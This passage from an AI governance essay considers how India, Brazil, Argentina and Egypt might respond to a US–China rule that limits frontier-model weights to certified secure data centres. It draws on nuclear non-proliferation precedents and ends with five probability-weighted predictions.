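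Suppose the United States and China agreed that a state could hold the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations only if it met a security standard. An international agency would certify the data centres. The standard might be the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached it. States without certified data centres could still use the models over the internet. The United States and China would both exempt their own armed forces.

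India, Brazil, Egypt and Argentina do not lead in building frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "AI middle power" for a place that has no frontier developer but can influence how companies use their models there, which describes India and Brazil well. For such countries, the rule would mostly restrict downloads. It would not have covered two of the best-known open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but it would cover larger successors. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

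India could meet the standard in its commercial data centres and would probably be willing to. It would object to the military exemption, which would again put China above it. It would probably offer to separate its civilian and military sites, as it did with its nuclear plants. It has a large market and Washington wants it as a partner, so it might well get its own exemption.

Brazil needs American licences for advanced chips, and refusing outright would put them at risk. It would probably accept the standard for commercial data centres and keep inspectors away from military ones, as it has tried to do with the navy's centrifuge workshops. It might also ask for Brazilian inspectors to take part.

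Argentina would probably sign first. President Milei is close to Washington, as Carlos Menem was when Argentina gave up its Condor II missile. The two neighbours could inspect each other's data centres, but a future Argentine government might be less keen.

Egypt's answer would depend on Israel. If Israel won certification for its civilian data centres while its military ones stayed closed, Egypt would have the same complaint it makes about the reactor at Dimona. Egypt would lose little by refusing, because Egyptians could still use the models over the internet. If the founders cut off that access too, Egypt would face a much harder choice than it has over the Additional Protocol, and its record would be little help in predicting what it would do.

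The founders could meet some of these objections without giving up much. They could drop the military exemption from the text and accept inspection of a few of their own sites. They could also let the agency certify a state by majority vote, so that no single rival could keep India or Egypt out.

### Five predictions

These predictions assume that the United States, with or without China, creates a rule of this kind by 2030. The percentages are rough judgements from a small number of cases.

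1. Most governments will comply, including many that call the rule discriminatory (85 percent). Of the 25 states that opposed the NPT or abstained in 1968, all but India later joined. More than 50 states staying out for five years, at the price of losing access to chips, would refute this.
2. The complaint will do more to block later additions than to keep states out at the start (75 percent). Brazil and Egypt joined the NPT and then refused the Additional Protocol. The prediction fails if, within ten years, the founders tighten the inspections and every member with large data centres accepts.
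3. India will refuse to sign as a lower-tier state if the rule names China as an upper-tier one (80 percent). It did so in 1968 and then waited forty years for an exemption. An Indian signature without a separate deal on better terms would prove this wrong.
4. Brazil will open its data centres more readily to inspectors it helps to supply than to a purely international team (60 percent). The only support is its joint agency with Argentina, so confidence is low. Brazil could refute this by accepting international inspectors alone, or by turning down a shared scheme.
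5. Refusing a closed model to a capable country will set it back by months, not years (65 percent). India's rocket engine points the other way, so this rests mainly on Epoch AI's measurement of open models. A gap of more than two years between the best open and closed models would refute it, and China could produce one by ending open releases.

The first and fifth predictions are in tension. Governments in these cases mostly complied when refusing would have meant losing something they needed. If an excluded country can download a nearly equal model within a year, it has less reason to accept inspection, and the founders are left with chips as their leverage over it.
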